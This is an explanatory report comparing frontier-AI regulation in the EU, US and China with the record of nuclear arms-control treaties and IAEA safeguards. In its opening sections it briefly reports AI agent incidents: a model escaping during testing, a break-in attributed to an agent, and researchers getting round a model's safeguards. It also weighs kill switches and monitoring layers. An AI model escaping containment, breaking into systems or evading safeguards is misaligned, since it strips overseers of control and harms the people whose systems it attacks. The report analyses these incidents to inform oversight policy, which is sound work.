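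The strongest power a regulator could have is to stop a training run. It would need a legal ground for the order, and registration or reports on computing power to know that the run is happening. Stopping a run need not destroy the work, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one. An order that covers only training therefore leaves the company free to use the copy it has saved. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

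A regulator that acts only when a model is released would miss earlier dangers, such as the model escaping during a test, being stolen, or being secretly used to design a successor. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for the bill to include rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

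### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

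The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

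The first test of these powers concerns the summer's agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office has asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January.

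The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, its powers over a model will be much weaker before the model goes on sale, when several of the gravest dangers could arise.

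### The US government

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The order gave government agencies 60 days to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before offering it to a first group of trusted partners.

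All of this is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured the 30-day limit when others wanted compulsory testing. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says an earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14. Coverage also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but good at designing a biological virus could fall outside the scheme.

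Companies may still feel that they have little choice. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers that refusing carries no penalty but could hurt their chances of winning government contracts. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) goes further and describes what is in effect a licensing system. By 13 October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

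The government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable supports Conner's description. After researchers found ways round the model's safeguards, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for Fable and the more powerful Mythos. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The restriction on Fable lasted about two weeks.

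Export controls are a poor substitute for a regulator's powers. They restrict foreign access, so a company that could confirm all its users were American might have kept selling a dangerous model at home. The government also had no published standard that Anthropic could meet in advance. The Economist complained that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along.

The main federal response to the summer's incidents was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the government's new official term for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier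 models should set up:

1. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

These controls cover training, which a check at release would miss. But no government official takes part in any of the four layers, and the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

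If a company breaks a voluntary promise, state and federal authorities may be able to sue it for misleading the public. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making such promises and to check that the promises match what the companies tell Congress and regulators.

### State laws and lawsuits

California's law is the main American law on frontier models now in force. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A single European fine could be 1,500 times as large for the company with $50 billion in sales in the earlier example. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,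 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model or gives the state an explicit power to stop training.

States can also sue AI developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can lead to damages or an order to change dangerous practices, but it usually begins after the harm and can take years. Its greatest effect may be on other developers, who now have to consider the cost of being sued.

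### China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies must do this before launching a public chatbot. Caixin Global contrasts these compulsory steps with Washington's voluntary approach, and adds that China requires labels on AI-generated content and ethical reviews.

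The security assessment is the closest existing equivalent to pre-approval, but its purpose is broader than preventing disasters. Much of the testing concerns content that the state forbids, along with discrimination and privacy violations. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they leave much the same gap before release as the European exemption might.

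### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose that a Californian company spends four months training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the next two months, only its own engineers use the model, to help design a successor. It then puts the model on sale in the United States and Europe. A Chinese company builds an equally capable model on the same schedule and offers it as a chatbot in China. Under the rules in force in early December 2026, the authorities would have these options:

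| Stage | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer must notify the Commission; power to intervene in dispute | No dedicated federal power; California can require incident reports and sue | No review under the generative AI rules |
| Internal use | Power to intervene in dispute | California receives summaries of catastrophic risk | No review under the generative AI rules |
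| Just before release | No approval needed | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; export controls in an emergency | Security assessment and filing |
| After release | Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Export controls and lawsuits | Authorities can suspend the service |

If the Californian company's model escaped in the third month and broke into a hospital's computers, no American or European regulator would have clear power to halt the training that day. California could ask a judge for an emergency order. Prosecutors might struggle to use hacking laws, which generally require intent to break in. The Commission could request information, but after the real break-in in July it did not do so until October.

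Suppose instead that the model shows no problems until the sixth month, when government testers find that it can help an amateur design a biological weapon. The June order gives them no power to block its release. The Commerce Department could send another export letter, and the Commission could order the model off the European market once it was there. Both steps would be too late if the company had already published the weights. Chinese authorities could block the chatbot before launch, but they might miss the danger because their assessment concentrates on other problems.

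### What the American proposals would add

None of the three main bills in Congress had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Amodei set out a separate plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposals differ mainly in these respects:

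| Proposal | Distinctive powers | Status or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders (July version) | Revised version sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions against others | Discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months to start |
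| Amodei's plan | Outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training | A company leader's proposal, with no general pause |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for how a power to stop training could work. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day.

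"Catastrophic" in that version means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction, so a regulator could use its strongest power without settling the dispute over existential risk. The time limits also make the power easier to accept, because a mistaken order would delay a model by weeks or months unless the secretary kept renewing it.

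Under the same version, federal bodies could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders, so the Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did with Fable. This would give companies a clear procedure but remove a tool the government might need if the new office were slow or understaffed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the official who would write most of the rules.

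Three representatives from each party sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline only on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

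One unresolved question is whether a federal law should replace state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws in a September draft that combined a duty of care with power to block unsafe models. Replacing state laws would give developers one set of rules to follow, but states could no longer make up for a weak federal regulator.

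Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act come closest to controlling the speed of development. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply to internal use, where current rules are weakest, and would give evaluators time to study the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had earlier described political institutions as very slow.

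Sacks called Anthropic's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, had made nearly the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The November plan, published by Amodei, would give the government considerable power over training, so lawmakers should judge it separately from the leaked draft.

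### An industry-run regulator

In July 2026 The Economist proposed an industry body supervised by government, as in finance and electric power, rather than a government agency. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to tolerate and leave the technical work to this body. It might combine knowledge from AI companies, research groups and foreign bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested to the magazine a similar public-private regulator, modelled on the one for stockbrokers. The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* welcomed his idea as close to its own.

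In 2023 the magazine thought a dedicated regulator might become appropriate if the need arose. By July 2026 it held that rules were needed because the newest models could hack critical infrastructure and write recipes for biological weapons. It did not base this case on evidence of existential risk. It still preferred international rules, agreed especially by the United States and China, but thought there was little time. Hassabis expected other countries to adopt an American system if the United States went first.

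The American regulator for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version could make membership a condition of selling frontier models, and perhaps of training them.

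The main argument for this arrangement is expertise. An industry body could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and borrow specialists whom a government department could not hire. It would also give politicians less influence over individual releases. The Economist accused American politicians of "horse-trading with AI companies". A body with published tests could treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike even if the president favoured one of them.

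AI companies would have a conflict of interest if they funded and helped run the body that judges them. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to deal properly with dealers who coordinated prices at investors' expense. The danger would be greater in AI because there are so few developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can manage without any one of them. A body that depended on five laboratories could not easily expel OpenAI or Google, and its members might all benefit from setting a low standard.

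Outsiders also have recent reason to doubt that companies will act on bad news. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day OpenAI signed the White House accord that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. An industry body would hear such warnings only if it had its own access to the company's records and staff.

Government supervision can reduce the conflict of interest. A law could give people from outside the industry a majority on the body's board, set fees by a formula so that companies could not use them as leverage, and let evaluators report directly to the government. The government would also need enough experts of its own to recognise when the body had made a test too easy. The government should keep the emergency power to stop a model, because otherwise a rival's employees might help decide whether a company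 could continue its research.

The American electric power industry offers a precedent for making voluntary standards binding. Its reliability standards were voluntary for decades. Congress provided for compulsory ones in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability body still drafts the standards, but a federal commission has to approve them and can order new ones. The White House accord also leaves open turning its four layers of control into law.

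## What have nuclear treaties achieved, and what did they depend on?

People who want an AI treaty like "the nuclear treaty" could be thinking of several different agreements. Since 1945 governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons in four main ways:

| Kind of agreement | Main examples | Bargain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | Baruch Plan (1946), never adopted | The United States gives up its bombs once a world authority controls all dangerous nuclear activity | The authority itself |
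| Test bans | Treaties of 1963 and 1996 | Every party gives up some or all test explosions | National sensors, later a worldwide network |
| Non-proliferation | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Most states give up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament | The IAEA |
| Superpower limits | SALT I (1972), INF (1987), START I (1991), New START (2010) | Each side limits its weapons if the other does | The two rivals check each other |

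Only the superpower agreements limited large existing arsenals, and the IAEA had no part in them.

### The plan for international ownership

Physicists worried about a nuclear arms race before the first bomb exploded. The Danish Nobel laureate Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill of the danger in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Support for international control spread after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet diplomats put the subject last on a long agenda, but Stalin agreed to a UN commission on it in December 1945.

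The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, so the report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own all fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. A history by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, notes that the IAEA now relies on inspections, the approach the report rejected. The authority would also have done advanced research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an agency that only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognise new threats.

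President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch added penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Under it, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out the controls. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

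Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and distrusted each other, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope in the idea. They conclude that radical plans can win official support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that some of that support may be cynical. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

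### From Hiroshima to the first treaties

The effects of a nuclear weapon on a city were clear from August 1945, but the IAEA did not open until 1957. The first test ban followed in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then, five countries had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them.

Even undisputed evidence of danger was therefore not enough to produce a treaty. It led to negotiations in 1946, but countries still had to agree on who would disarm first and who would enforce the rules.

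The IAEA grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Countries that exported reactors and uranium wanted to know that buyers would not use them for weapons. At first the agency inspected only some of these exports.

The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers nearly went to war. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes a retired diplomat who helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty as calling the crisis "the trigger" for serious talks. Years of public alarm over radioactive fallout from tests also contributed.

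Governments did not require evidence that nuclear war could end humanity before they signed these treaties. Many people feared that it might, but scientists did not publish the first major studies of "nuclear winter", a collapse of the climate and harvests after a nuclear war, until 1983. The Economist's condition for AI treaties is stricter in that respect than the one governments applied to nuclear weapons.

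A government that waits for a clear warning about AI before it acts may still be years away from a treaty when the warning comes. The atomic bombings of 1945 were about as clear a warning as possible, yet the arms race ran for 18 years before the first test ban.

### Three inspections or seven

The superpowers originally wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Sensors could detect explosions in the air from far away, but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union feared they would spy.

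By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed over how inspections would work, so a compromise of five might not have saved the talks.

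Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests could always argue that a country might cheat by exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavity to muffle the blast. This method was real but difficult, and digging the cavity might reveal the plan. Supporters of a ban emphasised these difficulties, while opponents treated any remaining chance that cheating could succeed as a reason to reject the ban.

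The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where countries could check for violations with their own equipment. Radioactive fallout declined, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued to develop new warheads.

Governments agreed a complete ban on nuclear tests only in 1996, and it has never entered into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Baker counted eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An organisation set up by the treaty has nevertheless built a network of about 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

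The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly carrying out a smaller test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that the stations recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, and that the organisation could not determine their cause from this data alone. Inspections might settle the question, but the treaty does not allow them until it enters into force.

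### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, to keep them but requires these countries to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from more advanced countries. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

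Many countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The five nuclear-weapon states eased these worries by volunteering to accept safeguards on civilian plants of their own. These inspections made the arrangement look fairer, though they cannot stop the five states from making bombs, since those states may withdraw material from safeguards.

### How safeguards work

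The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining enough suitable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track. Each state reports what material it has and where, and its plants keep accounts of it. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing the material and measuring its radiation. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material.

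Inspectors have to know how much missing material would matter and how soon they must notice. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the amount a "significant quantity". With that much material, the agency can't exclude the possibility that a state could make a bomb, even after normal losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

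| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, as in most reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

(Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more.)

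*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection deadlines should roughly match these times. Baker reports that inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. A state that stole plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could therefore finish the bomb parts before the next one, unless a camera or surprise inspection exposed the theft. Critics also think that the significant quantities are too high and that a skilled state could make a bomb with between an eighth and half as much.

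Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a state wants to steal 8 kg. It could empty four cans and fill them with something else. Inspectors would have to check about 440 cans to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, but a quick reading of weight and radiation should be enough to expose a fake. The state could instead take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would then need precise measurements to notice the loss, but they would have to measure only 22 cans to have the same 90% chance. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

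All this costs surprisingly little. The agency's budget for verification in 2022 was about $150 million.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Accurate records of declared nuclear material don't help if a state builds a secret supply. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had come close to making a bomb. Iraq had done some of the work in buildings next to those that the IAEA was regularly inspecting.

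The people who designed the safeguards around 1970 had considered this danger. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and thought most states would find it too hard to build a complete fuel supply of their own. They also believed governments would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere. By 1991 several of these assumptions had failed, but the agreements were hard to change.

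The IAEA began by using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. In 1997 it adopted a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept such an agreement must report more of their activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. They can ask for access almost anywhere in the country, although a state that can't provide it may offer another way to answer their questions.

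States can refuse an Additional Protocol, and many have not adopted one. Even with the powers a protocol grants, the IAEA relies heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips on where to look. It can also take years to clear a country of suspicion. In 2021 its search for undeclared activities was still unfinished in 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

### Limits between the superpowers

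The United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting weapons they could count from space. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped long-range missiles and missile defences. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections as spying, so each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

This worked because missile silos and submarines are large and hard to hide. But the cap covered missiles rather than warheads, which satellites could not count. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing while they complied.

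Inspections became possible in the 1980s, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to accept them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each country could station 30 monitors outside a missile factory in the other. The monitors were not allowed inside, but they measured, weighed and sometimes X-rayed large objects leaving the factory.

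START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons, which mattered more to both countries. Its successor, New START, let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. Officials had learned from experience that inspections could work without revealing too many secrets.

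The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The treaties helped by making the cuts predictable and visible. But the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for such large arsenals, and both sides made some cuts without a treaty.

Verification did not protect the agreements from political disputes. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had worked adequately, but Russia denied the charge, and there was no court or police force to appeal to. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

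New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed (ready-to-use) warheads each. It did not cover stored warheads, which numbered roughly 3,500, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). Each year, the two countries exchanged data twice and could each carry out up to 18 inspections. They stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Both governments promised to keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check that the other did.

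New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the United States and Russia were not negotiating one. Russia's foreign minister said a week later that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration considers further arms control impossible without China, whose arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce theirs first.

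### States that held back, cheated or left

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built before joining.

The treaty is not the only reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. The United States protects many countries that could build a bomb, including Germany and Japan, and it pressed others to abandon their programmes. Some governments probably never wanted a bomb. The treaty still made restraint easier, because a country that held back had some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same.

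Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None is known to have tried to steal a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. This suggests that the accounting deterred theft, but states cheated at other sites instead, and inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and the IAEA took several years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

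North Korea shows that finding a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, inspectors found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A decade of negotiations followed, including a deal with the United States to freeze the programme, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can't punish a state itself. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. These are the same five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Baruch had wanted to remove that veto in 1946.

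In this case the council did impose sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept closer inspection in exchange for having them lifted. The agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. It began to collapse in 2018, when the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually broke the limits.

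Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, wrote at the time that hardly anyone doubted the International Atomic Energy Agency's main findings about Iran, and that "bombs are still falling". The remaining dispute was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors can measure uranium much more easily than they can establish a government's intentions.

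Since the attack, Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). This material is 60% uranium-235, so it amounts to about ten significant quantities. The agency doesn't know where it is now.

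Inspectors had also planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026. According to the Associated Press, Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

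Iran is still legally bound to admit inspectors, and its refusal increases suspicion. But other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors won't protect them from attack. If so, force may have delayed Iran's programme but somewhat weakened the inspection system for all other countries.

### The review conference of 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it, and they decide by consensus. The conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three in a row had never failed before.

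The main obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states, which resisted serious talks on disarmament. Despite their other disputes, they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five enforce the limits on other countries but neglect their own commitment to disarm.

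The failure did not change members' legal obligations, and the IAEA continues its inspections. But over time, if enough countries conclude that the nuclear powers will never disarm, they may become less willing to accept stricter inspections, or may eventually leave the treaty.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, gives some idea of what inspections add to a treaty. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which other countries learned about mainly from defectors.

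Biological weapons are unusually hard to inspect. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. To tell which, an inspector might have to examine a company's most valuable processes. Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the effort failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. One reason for the failure was concern about protecting commercial secrets. Governments also disagreed over defensive research and export controls.

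The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspection agency, modelled on the IAEA. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request an inspection at short notice, which the accused state may not refuse, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

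Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but it hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again. Investigators established that it was responsible, and member states suspended some of its rights under the convention. The inspections produced evidence and led to the destruction of many weapons, but they did not stop a government that was willing to accept the penalties.

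Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that verification is essential. The comparison supports them but doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the chemical treaty also benefited from better timing. Governments finished it just after the Cold War, when they were more willing to accept intrusive inspections.

### Fewer verified agreements

The 1990s were exceptional for arms control agreements with independent checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% had no oversight. The others provided for consultation between members, self-reporting or, at the strictest level, independent checks. States concluded 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s,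 one of which was New START.

These numbers depend on how researchers classify each treaty. Wan and colleagues include the SALT talks in the period when states built up independent inspection, although SALT I relied on satellites alone. The five Central Asian states agreed in 2006 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons under IAEA safeguards, which could count as a verified agreement in a decade classified as having none. Some decline was also to be expected, because by 2000 most countries had joined the main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

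Wan and colleagues think verified agreements require "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", though trust may be the wrong word, since rivals that trusted each other would have less need of inspectors. The INF Treaty, for example, followed some of the tensest years of the Cold War. The American and Soviet governments did need to believe that an agreement would leave them safer than continuing the arms race, and that inspections would reveal cheating without exposing too many secrets.

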